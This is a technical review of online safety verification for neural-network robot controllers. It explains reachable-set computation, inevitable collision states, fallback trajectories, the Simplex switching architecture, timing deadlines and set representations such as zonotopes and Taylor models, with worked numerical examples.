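# Online safety verification for learned robot controllers under real-time constraints

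## The controller, the plan and the time available for a check

Online safety verification means checking a robot's next motion just before it happens and blocking it if it could end in a collision or some other forbidden state. The technique matters most for robots with a learned controller, a neural network that acquired its behaviour from human demonstrations (imitation learning) or from trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning). Nobody can read the rules such a network follows from its millions of parameters, so a second program checks each proposed motion and accepts or rejects it. The program usually has between a fraction of a millisecond and a few tens of milliseconds for each check.

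### The replanning loop

Many learned controllers for robot arms output a plan, which is a sequence of actions covering a period called the horizon. In each cycle, the robot observes its surroundings, the controller proposes a plan, and the check accepts or rejects it. If the plan is accepted, the robot executes only the first part, then starts the next cycle with a new observation. It discards the remaining actions because they are based on a camera image that would be out of date by the time it executed them.

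*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested this loop on a real arm working next to people. The main controller was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a plan over several rounds of refinement. It took in two camera images and the arm's joint angles and returned 16 actions spaced 33 milliseconds apart, about half a second of motion. The arm carried out six of them and then got a new plan, so the replanning period, the time between one plan and the next, was about 200 milliseconds.

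A system like this has three rates that are easy to confuse. The policy, or controller, produces a plan five times a second. The safety check runs a thousand times a second, so each plan is checked roughly 200 times, each time using the latest measurement of where the person is. A lower-level motor controller converts joint commands into torques at its own rate, commonly hundreds of times a second or more, and has no information about obstacles. Not every robot runs the policy and the safety check at separate rates. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-tenth-scale racing car that computes a steering command and checks it in the same 50-millisecond cycle.

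### Why the check sits outside the controller

It is difficult to prove the network safe before deployment and so skip the online check, because the network's behaviour away from its training data is unknown. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings among the persistent weaknesses of learned policies, along with opacity and vulnerability to inputs crafted by an adversary. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), describes the guarantees from reinforcement learning without a model of the robot as "none intrinsic".

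Recent benchmarks show how quickly performance can fall. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from eight vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The tests, run in simulation, kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's set-up, such as the camera mounting or the rate of the control loop. Success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest. It would also have been hard to guess which changes mattered. At the middle severity, remounting the scene camera cut success nearly in half, while noise in the arm's reported position did no measurable harm.

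Those figures count finished tasks, not collisions, and the two can come apart badly. With the safety check switched off, the controllers that Römer and colleagues tested still completed 79% of their tasks. They also spent 56% of the time in violation of the safety limits, and every single run contained a violation. (A violation here means moving with too much energy at a moment when contact was possible. It does not mean that the arm hit someone.)

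A second reason is that nobody knows where the obstacles will be until the robot is running. A proof done at design time would have to cover every position of every hand that might reach across the table. Musau and colleagues add that the tools for analysing networks directly do not scale to the networks used in practice, which may have millions or billions of parameters.

An outside check needs only the current state and the proposed motion. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a turn in 2016. The aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before an automatic system detected the coming ground collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system did this without a model of the pilot. For the same reason, engineers can retrain or replace a learned controller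 without verifying the check again, though Hobbs and colleagues caution that this does not excuse using an untrustworthy controller.

### What the check has to establish

The state of a robot, written x, is the list of numbers that fixes how it will move next under given inputs. For an arm these are mainly the joint angles and joint velocities. The dynamics f describe how the state changes:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

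Here u is the control input that the plan prescribes, and w is the disturbance, which represents whatever the model leaves out, such as friction, a gust of wind, or a payload heavier than expected. The engineer cannot predict w but assumes it stays within a bounded set W. Because sensors are imperfect, the check starts from a set X₀ of possible current states rather than a single state.

The reachable set contains all the states the robot could be in at a given time. With the plan fixed, the definition that Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) give in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* reads

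R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and w(s) ∈ W for all s ∈ [0, t] }

where ξ(t; x₀, w) is the state at time t if the robot starts from x₀ and meets the disturbance w along the way. The reachable set over a whole horizon T, written R([0, T]), is the union of R(t) over all times from 0 to T. Now let Λ be the unsafe set, the states the robot must never enter. The plan is safe over the horizon if the two sets have no point in common:

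R([0, T]) ∩ Λ = ∅

On the racing car, Λ consists of the track boundaries, the fixed obstacles and the reachable sets of the other cars over the same horizon. Combining the sets over the whole horizon is simple but strict, since it rules out passing through a spot that another car has already left. A check can instead compare the sets moment by moment, as the robot arm's check does.

Reachable sets usually can't be computed exactly. For many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. Practical tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the true one. If the over-approximation doesn't intersect Λ, neither does the true set. A check is sound if it never passes an unsafe plan when its model and bounds hold.

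That proviso matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose a cart starts within 2 centimetres of zero and drives toward a wall at 60 centimetres, at a speed of 1 metre per second, give or take 0.1. After half a second it can be no further than 57 centimetres from zero, so a half-second plan is safe. A tool that pads its sets by 4 centimetres would put the limit at 61 and reject the plan. If the speed can actually vary by 0.2 metres per second, the cart can reach 62 centimetres, and a check that used the old bound would approve a plan that can hit the wall, even though its arithmetic was correct.

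A check can make two errors, refusing a safe plan (a false reject) or passing an unsafe one (a false accept). Over-approximation makes false rejects more common in order to avoid false accepts. This makes sense because a false accept can put a moving arm into a person, whereas a false reject normally causes a pause, during which the robot carries out a fallback, a manoeuvre (usually a stop) that an earlier check has already passed. False rejects still matter, because a check that refused every plan would be sound but would never let the robot move. At a thousand checks a second, even a false-reject rate of one in a thousand would interrupt the robot about once a second if the errors fell independently.

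### How long the check may take

Sensing and planning use part of each replanning period, so only the rest is available for the check. In a target-tracking experiment with *EdgePace* (2026), a scheduler for small onboard computers, the robot sensed and acted every 50 milliseconds, and each command was due within 40 milliseconds of the sensor reading it was based on. Such a limit is called a deadline, the latest time at which a result is still useful. A verdict that arrives later counts as a failure even if it is correct, because the robot has moved in the meantime. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

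Delay by itself also makes robots fail more often. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) reports that robots completed about 88% of moving tasks when decisions took up to five times as long as normal, but 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty. When the *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) benchmark delayed the actions of several learned controllers, they kept, on average, less than half of their normal success rate. Neither experiment involved a safety check, but a slow check between the controller and the motors would add the same kind of delay.

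A program is guaranteed to meet a deadline only if its worst-case execution time, the longest it can ever take on the given hardware, is short enough. Its average running time is a poor guide to this maximum. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that a single instruction can take several orders of magnitude longer depending on what the processor has just been doing, such as whether the data it needs is already in fast memory. Timing a program many times and keeping the slowest run will generally underestimate the true maximum. A guarantee therefore needs a calculated upper bound that is never below the true maximum and, ideally, not far above it. This bound over-approximates the possible running times, just as a computed reachable set over-approximates the possible states.

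The clearest measurements come from outside robotics. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran a small network that had to produce an output every millisecond. On an otherwise idle processor core, it took a third of a millisecond, and its slowest run was barely longer than the median. When four other programs competed for the same core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. On the same processor and under the same load, the same network missed none when it had real-time priority, a setting that lets urgent work interrupt the rest.

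Robots face this problem whenever the check shares a computer with a large model. In simulations reported in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, a motor-control task running beside a language model missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory reduced that only to 72%, because the language model's long computations occupied the processor until they finished. Reserving a core for the urgent task helps, but *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found occasional very slow responses even on a reserved core when other programs put load on the same machine.

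Published timings of robot monitors need to be read carefully. The learned monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) takes 27 milliseconds on average in a control period of 100 milliseconds, and it missed none of 500 deadlines. But 500 trials without a miss cannot rule out a miss rate of about 0.6%, which at ten actions a second would mean a miss about every 17 seconds. The monitor also runs while the robot is executing the action, so it adds almost no waiting time. A check that took as long but had to finish before the motion began would delay the motion by the full 27 milliseconds, unless the plan arrived early enough for the check to finish in time.

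A check should not be stopped halfway to save time, because a verdict based on part of the reachable set leaves the rest unexamined. For that reason, Musau and colleagues insist that the whole test must run before the car acts on the result. Their car used ordinary Linux, without a real-time operating system, and they accepted an occasional missed deadline. How a missed deadline affects safety depends on what the robot does when it has no verdict. If it rejects the plan by default, a late verdict on a safe plan becomes another false reject, but if it executes the plan anyway, a late verdict on an unsafe plan is as bad as a false accept.

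### Two ways to reach a verdict

Formal reachability analysis computes an over-approximation of the reachable set for the proposed plan and tests whether it touches the unsafe set. It usually starts from the set of possible current states and pushes it forward through the dynamics in short time steps, enlarging it enough at each step to cover the disturbance and the numerical error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 programs that judge robot behaviour, classes it with the formal methods, whose criterion exists before the robot moves. Some systems do most of the set computation in advance and leave only the comparison with the sensed obstacles for run time.

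A learned safety classifier is a network that takes in the state, and usually the plan, and predicts whether a violation will follow. A slow but trusted procedure called the oracle, often a reachability tool, labels its training examples in advance. At run time, each verdict takes one pass through the network. Earlier work by Allen and colleagues, summarised by Musau and colleagues, used a similar idea, replacing the reachable-set computation with simple learned models, mainly support vector machines and linear regression. These models ran about four orders of magnitude faster and came with statistical guarantees instead of a proof.

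## What it means for a plan of limited length to be safe

The test R([0, T]) ∩ Λ = ∅ covers only the period up to the horizon T. If a plan passes, the robot will not collide during that period, provided the model and its bounds hold. Passing does not show that the robot can still avoid a collision after T, which is a stronger claim. When people call a robot safe, they usually mean something stronger still, that it will never enter the unsafe set. This requires that an escape maneuver exist at every moment, and that the controller has one available and executes it when needed.

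### Inevitable collision states

Suppose a vehicle on a straight track is moving at 6 m/s toward a wall 5 metres away, and its brakes can slow it at no more than 3 m/s². The controller proposes to brake as hard as possible for one second. In that second the vehicle covers 4.5 metres and does not hit the wall, so a check with a one-second horizon passes the plan. The vehicle is then half a metre from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s, and needs 1.5 metres to stop. It hits the wall about 0.2 seconds after the plan ends. No other plan would have prevented the collision, because stopping from 6 m/s takes 6 metres and the wall was 5 metres away.

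Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave such situations their name. An inevitable collision state is one from which the robot eventually collides whatever it does. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, writes the definition as

s is an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every φ ∈ Φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision state

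where Φ contains every control input the robot could apply from now on, without any time limit, and φ(s, t) is the state it reaches at time t. With a wall at distance d and maximum braking a, the vehicle is in such a state whenever its speed exceeds √(2ad). At 5 metres that limit is about 5.5 m/s, so the vehicle in the example was only half a metre per second too fast.

A robot may need a larger gap and a longer horizon when obstacles move. If an obstacle approaches head-on at speed v_b and the robot can only move along the same line, Fraichard shows that the robot needs a gap of (v + v_b)²/2a, because it has to stop and then reverse until it is backing away at the obstacle's speed. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s with the same brakes, the gap is 0.375 metres for a wall and 1.5 metres for a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s. A horizon equal to the stopping time is long enough when all obstacles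 are stationary, but no fixed horizon is long enough in general when they move, because a collision that the robot can no longer avoid may lie arbitrarily far in the future.

Fraichard also examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and a robotic wheelchair, and found that each ignored either the future motion of obstacles or everything beyond a time limit. The robots had still worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. He conjectured that people had moved out of the way. If he was right, a lack of collisions among attentive adults is weak evidence that a robot is safe in the third, permanent sense.

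### Ending every plan in a fallback

No program can simulate an endless future in a few milliseconds, but a finite check can establish lasting safety if the checked motion reaches, by the end of the horizon, a state in which the robot can easily be shown to remain safe indefinitely. For example, a wheeled robot parked where nothing will run into it stays safe for as long as it stays parked. Hobbs and colleagues give equivalents for machines that cannot simply stop, such as a holding circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft.

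Pek and Althoff make this precise for cars in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. They call a trajectory collision-free if it avoids every obstacle within the horizon, and invariably safe if it also ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. They define a safe state recursively, as one from which a collision-free trajectory leads to another safe state. To avoid circularity, they use a standstill behind another stopped vehicle as the base case. They then work backwards in short time steps, finding the states from which the car can reach the base case, then the states from which it can reach those, and so on.

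The exact set takes too long to compute while driving, so Pek and Althoff use an under-approximation, a smaller set guaranteed to lie inside the exact one. They build it from formulas for safe following distances and for swerving into the next lane. Underestimating a set of safe states is conservative, as is overestimating a reachable set.

The fallback also has to branch off from the plan at some point. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) check one replanning period of the intended motion, 0.1 seconds in their simulations, followed by a braking manoeuvre to a safe state. They don't check the rest of the intended plan, because the car will have replaced it by then. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff find the last moment along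 the intended motion at which an escape still exists and start the fallback there, so that the safety system interferes no earlier than it must.

Learned controllers need this treatment because their plans usually end in mid-movement. For example, the robot arm that Römer and colleagues tested plans half a second of a longer task at a time, and the last action in a plan need not bring the arm to a stop. The fallback can come from an ordinary braking program that needs no information about the network. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to a car whose manoeuvres a large language model chooses. The program computes fail-safe solutions alongside the model's choice, and on a motorway the permanently safe end state can be one where a provably correct cruise controller takes over.

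A fallback can help keep a robot safe even if it never runs. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan describe their backup controller for two drones as a certificate that safety is still attainable. Their program adjusts the drones' commands so that the backup would still work if needed, and it computes the reachable set under the backup in less than five milliseconds.

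### The induction argument

Time is divided into cycles, with cycle k starting at time t_k. A trajectory is verified if it starts from the robot's actual state, avoids the unsafe set throughout, and ends in a permanently safe state. The proof must show that the robot has a verified trajectory at the start of every cycle.

At t₀ the robot is standing in a permanently safe state, and "stay here" is a verified trajectory. Now suppose the robot has a verified trajectory at t_k. It follows the first part of it during cycle k, which is safe by assumption. Meanwhile the controller proposes a new plan, and the program attaches a fallback and checks the combination. One of two things happens by t_{k+1}:

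- The check accepts the new trajectory in time. The robot switches to it and so has a verified trajectory.
- The check rejects it, or has not finished. The robot carries on along the old trajectory. The remainder of a verified trajectory is itself verified, because it avoids the unsafe set and ends in the same safe state.

Either way, the robot has a verified trajectory at t_{k+1}, and by induction it has one at every later cycle. Since it moves only along verified trajectories, it never enters the unsafe set. Orzechowski and colleagues use this argument for their planner.

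The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller. It also holds when verdicts arrive late, as long as the robot treats them as rejections. The robot keeps moving while the check runs, so the check has to start from the states the robot could occupy at t_{k+1}. An implementation can easily start it from the current measurement by mistake, and then it verifies a trajectory that the robot can no longer follow.

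### What the argument assumes

A robot that starts in an inevitable collision state has no verified trajectory to follow, so even a perfect check cannot prevent a collision. For the vehicle 5 metres from the wall, a check with a longer horizon would correctly reject every plan, but the vehicle would still crash. The usual precaution is to start from rest in a clear space.

The check also has to be sound in every cycle. Once it accepts an unsafe plan, the robot leaves its old trajectory and may be unable to carry out the old fallback from where it is. If one accepted plan in a million were unsafe, a robot that accepted five plans a second would start an unsafe one about every 56 hours. That rate is tolerable for some robots but far too high for others, which is why the error rate of a learned classifier matters so much here.

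The robot also has to execute the fallback as the model predicts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this premise can fail. A wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. Every 50 milliseconds, a program predicted the robot's next state and handed control to a trusted path-following controller if that state lay outside a region from which the controller provably recovers. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs, even though the experimenters reversed its steering for three seconds in each.

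On the real robot, with faults injected again, the robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres under the same one-step rule, depending on the set-up. The equations had left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead, so that the trusted controller took over earlier, kept the robot within 0.69 metres in every set-up. With a prediction time of half a second, three of 43 interventions still broke the limit when the program could choose between two trusted controllers. Jäger and colleagues found the longer prediction time by trial, so it is a tuned margin and does not restore the proof.

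The last premise is that obstacles stay within assumed bounds. Pek and Althoff assume that other cars do not reverse in their lane, exceed a set top speed or accelerate harder than a known limit. If another driver breaks the rules and hits the car, Pek and Althoff hold that their vehicle is not accountable. That is reasonable as law, but "safe" then means only that the vehicle will not cause a collision. A stopped robot can still be hit. Robotics has a weaker standard, passive safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. Stopping is also wrong in some places. Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop as a safe state when a car keeps to its lane, but not when it is crossing or merging into other traffic.

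The bounds have to cover obstacles that the robot has not seen yet. In one of Orzechowski and colleagues' simulations, a car approached a junction where a container hid the road to one side. When the planner considered only visible vehicles, the car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, saw another vehicle emerge and braked at full force, but too late. When the planner assumed that a vehicle could be behind the container, the car slowed early and stopped in time. If no vehicle had been there, the car could have continued after slowing to about 2.4 m/s, roughly as a careful driver would.

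### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to build a fallback into a control system. Engineers originally devised it so that they could upgrade a controller while the machine was in use. It combines an untrusted controller, which performs well but is unverified; a trusted controller, which is simpler and has a safety proof; and a rule for switching between them. The racing car of Musau and colleagues follows this pattern, with a neural network as the untrusted controller.

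The switching rule depends on a set of recoverable states, written ℛ. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of states that break no safety limit and from which the trusted controller keeps the system inside ℛ for ever. If the untrusted controller proposes action a in state s, and f(s, a) is the state one step later, the rule has to satisfy the condition stated in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019):

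f(s, a) ∉ ℛ ⇒ switch to the trusted controller

The same induction argument applies, with "the state is in ℛ" in place of "the robot has a verified trajectory". A common implementation shrinks ℛ by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switches as soon as the current state leaves the smaller set. For a robot that moves at up to 1.5 m/s with a time step of 50 milliseconds, the position margin would be 7.5 centimetres.

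Engineers can compute ℛ in advance, or they can test at run time whether the predicted state is in ℛ by simulating the trusted controller from that state. Jäger and colleagues did most of the computation in advance, which took about 100 minutes per trusted controller. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot, each then took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulating at run time copes better with a changing environment, and that the two approaches combine well because a larger precomputed safe set can be reached with a shorter simulation.

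Returning control to the untrusted controller requires a separate rule. If that controller resumes as soon as the state is back inside ℛ, it may push the state straight out again, and the two controllers then alternate rapidly, which wears out the actuators. The usual solution is hysteresis, which makes the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away. Jäger and colleagues measure the distance from the path with an energy-like function V(x) and return control only when V(x) ≤ αc, where c marks the edge of a small region around the path and α is at most 1. In their simulations, varying α between 0.8 and 1 made no systematic difference, probably because the robot switched away well outside that region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead uses a dwell time, a minimum period for which the trusted controller stays in charge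 so that the robot can settle.

The same robot later drove an outdoor course under a network trained on human driving, with predictions 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the trusted controller stepped in about once per run, never for much more than a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to assess rare failures well, but they show that the trusted controller need not do most of the driving.

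In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the Simplex literature assumes a verified trusted controller and a correct switching rule, and that the safety guarantee is lost if these assumptions are not proved. The proof is hard because it has to cover unlimited time. A reachability tool can provide one if every newly computed set lies inside sets it has already examined, but accumulated over-approximation may prevent this even when the controller is safe. The resulting ℛ also tends to be too small, so Maderbacher and colleagues let it grow during operation. When the untrusted controller tries to leave ℛ, the trusted one takes over, and the program tries to prove that the states beyond the edge were recoverable. If it succeeds, it adds them to ℛ and does not interfere there again.

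Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce interventions in a riskier way. They check a simulated car, steered by a neural network, with a reachability test for collisions over a short horizon and a formula, proved in advance, for whether the car can still follow its waypoints at the permitted speeds. If only the waypoint condition fails, the network stays in control. The guarantee then covers only the short horizon, and the reachability test does not rule out an inevitable collision state just beyond it.

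### How speed sets the shortest useful horizon

When the permanently safe state is a standstill, the horizon has to be long enough for the robot to stop. Suppose the robot moves at speed v, takes a time τ to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a. The distance and time it needs are

d = vτ + v²/(2a)  and  t = τ + v/a

With a delay of τ = 0.1 s and a braking deceleration of a = 3 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.15 metres before the brakes act and 0.375 metres while braking, so it stops in 0.525 metres and 0.6 seconds. At 3 m/s it travels 0.3 metres and then 1.5 metres, so it stops in 1.8 metres and 1.1 seconds. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance and nearly doubles the stopping time.

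A half-second plan is therefore too short to contain a stop even at the lower speed, however conservative the network that produced it. The check has to extend past the end of the plan, along the fallback, and include whatever the robot will do before the fallback can begin. If the robot commits to 0.2 seconds of each new plan at constant speed, the horizon grows to 0.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s and 1.3 seconds at 3 m/s.

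A precomputed safe set can shorten the simulated part, since the trajectory may then end while the robot is still moving, but the formula that defines the set still includes the stopping distance. Gentler braking also lengthens the horizon. For comfort, Orzechowski and colleagues chose a braking rate of 4 m/s² for a car travelling at 9 m/s, although the tyres could have managed 8 m/s². This gave a horizon of 2.25 seconds. They note that other vehicles might occupy more of the road by the end of a longer horizon, so more plans fail the check.

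The same calculation also gives a speed limit when the check's horizon is fixed. With the same brakes and delay, a robot that must stop within half a second can go no faster than 1.2 m/s, or 0.6 m/s if it first follows the new plan for 0.2 seconds.

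## How reachability analysis works and why longer plans cost more

With the brakes and delays assumed above, a robot needs a horizon of 0.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s and 1.3 seconds at 3 m/s. A formal check covers that time in short steps. More steps take longer to compute, so the verdict may miss its deadline. The error from each step also feeds into the next, so more steps tend to make the over-approximation looser and cause more false rejects.

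### Moving a set forward in time

Forward set propagation simulates a whole set of states at once. It divides the horizon T into N = T/h steps of length h. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, write one step in simplified form as

X_k = M X_{k−1} ⊕ E

Here X_{k−1} is the set before the step, M is a matrix that approximates the dynamics near the middle of that set, and E is a set large enough to contain the error of the approximation. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other. For a robot, E also has to cover the disturbance. A check built on this update runs as follows:

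1. Enclose the current state, including its measurement error, in a set X₀.
2. Approximate the dynamics around the current set and push the set forward by h.
3. Bound the approximation error and the disturbance over the whole step, and enlarge the set by that amount.
4. Enclose the states that the robot passes through during the step, and test that enclosure against the obstacles. If they touch, reject the plan.
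5. Simplify the description of the set if it has grown too long, then return to instruction 2 until the time reaches T.

The earlier cart starts within 2 centimetres of zero and moves at between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. With steps of 0.1 seconds, its position lies between 7 and 13 centimetres after one step and between 43 and 57 after five. The enclosure for the fifth step must run from 34 to 57 centimetres, because the cart could be anywhere in that range during the step. A program that tested only the sets at the ends of the steps could miss a thin obstacle that a fast robot crosses during a step.

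The result is looser when the step is longer or the starting set is larger. Althoff and colleagues note that shrinking both can, in principle, make the enclosure as accurate as desired. A program with 50 milliseconds to finish doesn't have time to shrink them that far, and much of the skill in designing these tools lies in choosing a kind of set that stays reasonably tight with little computation per step.

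### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The set that takes the least computation is a box, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. It doesn't capture how the variables depend on each other. Suppose the cart drives forward for half a second, then reverses and drives back for another half second at the same speed. It ends where it started, within 2 centimetres of zero. But a box at the half-second mark contains every combination of positions from 43 to 57 centimetres and speeds from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, including impossible ones such as 57 centimetres at 0.9 m/s. Propagating that box back gives positions from −12 to 12 centimetres, six times the true width.

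A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators:

Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : every β_i lies between −1 and 1 }

At the half-second mark, the cart's zonotope has its centre at 0.5 metres and 1 m/s. One generator, (0.02, 0), represents the uncertain starting position. The other, (0.05, 0.1), represents the uncertain speed and changes position and speed together, so a cart that is 0.1 m/s faster is also 5 centimetres further along. On the way back, this 5-centimetre difference cancels, and the final position is correctly within 2 centimetres of zero.

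Zonotopes also make the update simple. The program applies M by multiplying the centre and each generator by it, and forms the Minkowski sum by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. The same sum takes a lot of computation for general polytopes, which are sets with flat faces. However, the list of generators grows at every step. A robot with 12 state variables that starts with 12 generators and gains 12 per step has 1,212 after 100 steps. Programs therefore limit the number of generators and replace the surplus with a simpler set, often a box around them, which brings back some of the looseness that the zonotope was meant to avoid.

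The choice of replacement affects how fast the sets grow. Krsmanović and colleagues compared several standard methods on eleven nonlinear test cases, and in some runs the sets grew so fast that the analysis failed. Their own method uses a one-step lookahead to determine whether to box each surplus generator or absorb it into the remaining ones. It produced tighter sets in almost all cases and took about 10% more computing time than the best competing method. A poor choice makes the set looser but never unsound, because every option encloses the original set.

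Zonotopes are convex, so the straight line between any two points in a zonotope stays inside it. Nonlinear dynamics can bend a set so that no convex shape fits it well. Zhang and Yap (2026) illustrate this in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* with the system x′ = 0, y′ = x², starting from the line segment between x = −1 and x = 1 at height zero. After one second, the segment has become the parabola y = x². Even with exact computation, any convex set that contains both ends of the parabola also contains the point (0, 1), which is about 0.62 from the nearest reachable state in the max norm. A collection of small boxes can follow the curve, but their program needed 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02.

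Taylor models handle curvature by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. That error depends on where the robot goes during the step, which has not been computed yet, so the program usually guesses an interval and puts it through the equations of motion. If the resulting interval lies inside the guess, the guess was large enough, and the program can repeat the calculation to shrink it. Otherwise, the program enlarges the guess and tries again.

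The number of terms in a polynomial rises steeply with its degree and its number of variables. The table shows how many numbers a program would store for a robot with 12 state variables.

| Set | Numbers stored | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 24 | A range for each variable | No links between variables |
| Zonotope, 120 generators | 1,452 | Linear links between variables | Grows at each step; cannot bend |
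| Taylor model, linear | 192 | Linear links to the starting state and time | All curvature goes into the interval |
| Taylor model, full degree 4 | 28,584 | Curved links to the starting state and time | Size rises steeply with dimension |

### Putting a neural network in the loop

A check on a fixed plan can ignore the network that produced the plan, but it may have to account for other networks. The robot may follow the plan using a second, smaller network that reads the current state and corrects the motors many times a second, so the commands depend on where in the set the robot is. The model of the dynamics may also be a network, such as one trained to predict how an object slides when the robot pushes it.

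Either way, the program needs a bound on the network's output for every input in the current set. Computing this bound exactly is infeasible for large networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case effort of known exact methods grows very quickly with network size. Most tools compute an over-approximation instead, often with CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced.

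CROWN works on the activation functions, which are the nonlinear parts of a network. For each one it finds two straight lines, one that stays above the function and one that stays below it, over the range of inputs that the neuron can receive. A common activation function, the ReLU, returns its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. The program combines these lines with the network's weights, working backward from the output to the input, and ends with two linear bounds on the whole network:

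A₁x + b₁ ≤ network(x) ≤ A₂x + b₂

The slope is useful because it preserves the link between the robot's state and the controller's response. Suppose a robot is up to 1 centimetre off its path, and the controller removes half of the error in each control cycle. After ten cycles, the true error is at most a thousandth of a centimetre. If the program records only that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5 centimetres, it has to allow for a robot that is 1 centimetre to the left and steers further left. The computed error then grows by half in every cycle and reaches 58 centimetres after ten, so the check would reject nearly everything the controller did, even though the controller is excellent.

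A digital controller normally calculates a command, holds it for a control interval δ, and then calculates the next. The program follows the same rhythm:

- At the start of the interval, it bounds the network's output over the current set.
- It adds the command to the state as an extra variable that stays constant, and propagates the dynamics through δ/h short steps.
- It takes the set at the end of the interval and bounds the network again.

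In a benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network controls a car's distance from the vehicle in front for five seconds and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. The program must therefore bound the network's output 50 times, and each time propagate the car's possible states forward to the next update. The four tools in their 2026 competition combined these two steps differently. CROWN-Reach, for instance, joined CROWN bounds to Taylor models, while JuliaReach used zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the car. The tool immrax treated every controller as though it updated continuously, so it analysed a slightly different system from the benchmark's.

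### How computing time grows

For a fixed step length, the number of steps is proportional to the horizon. With 10-millisecond steps, a horizon of 0.8 seconds takes 80 steps and one of 1.3 seconds takes 130. If each step takes half a millisecond to compute, the two checks take 40 and 65 milliseconds. A robot with 50 milliseconds available for checking can therefore check its plans at the lower speed, which uses the shorter horizon, but not at the higher speed.

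If the program never simplifies its zonotopes, the number of generators rises at every step, and the total work grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Simplifying them keeps the work per step constant but makes the computed sets looser. Using longer time steps would reduce their number, but the program would have to allow for a larger approximation error in each.

Parallel hardware helps least with long horizons, because each step starts from the set that the previous step produced. The program cannot compute step 50 until it has finished step 49. A graphics processor can check hundreds of plans at once, or hundreds of pieces of the same starting set, but it still has to compute the steps of each plan in order.

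### How looseness compounds

Computing time grows predictably, but the looseness can grow exponentially because of the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) defines this effect as the overestimation that comes from enclosing a set in a simpler shape. The overestimation compounds when the program uses that shape as the starting point of the next step.

Zhang and Yap work through a classic example. The system x′ = y, y′ = −x rotates every point around the origin at constant speed. A square of side 0.1 therefore stays a square of side 0.1 for ever. Suppose, though, that the program can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. After the square has turned by an angle θ, the smallest such box around it is wider by a factor of

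|cos θ| + |sin θ|

For 45 degrees this factor is √2. The program then rotates the larger box by another 45 degrees and boxes it again, which multiplies the side by √2 again. After eight steps, a full turn, the side has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, from 0.1 to 1.6. The true set is back where it began, but the computed box has 256 times its area.

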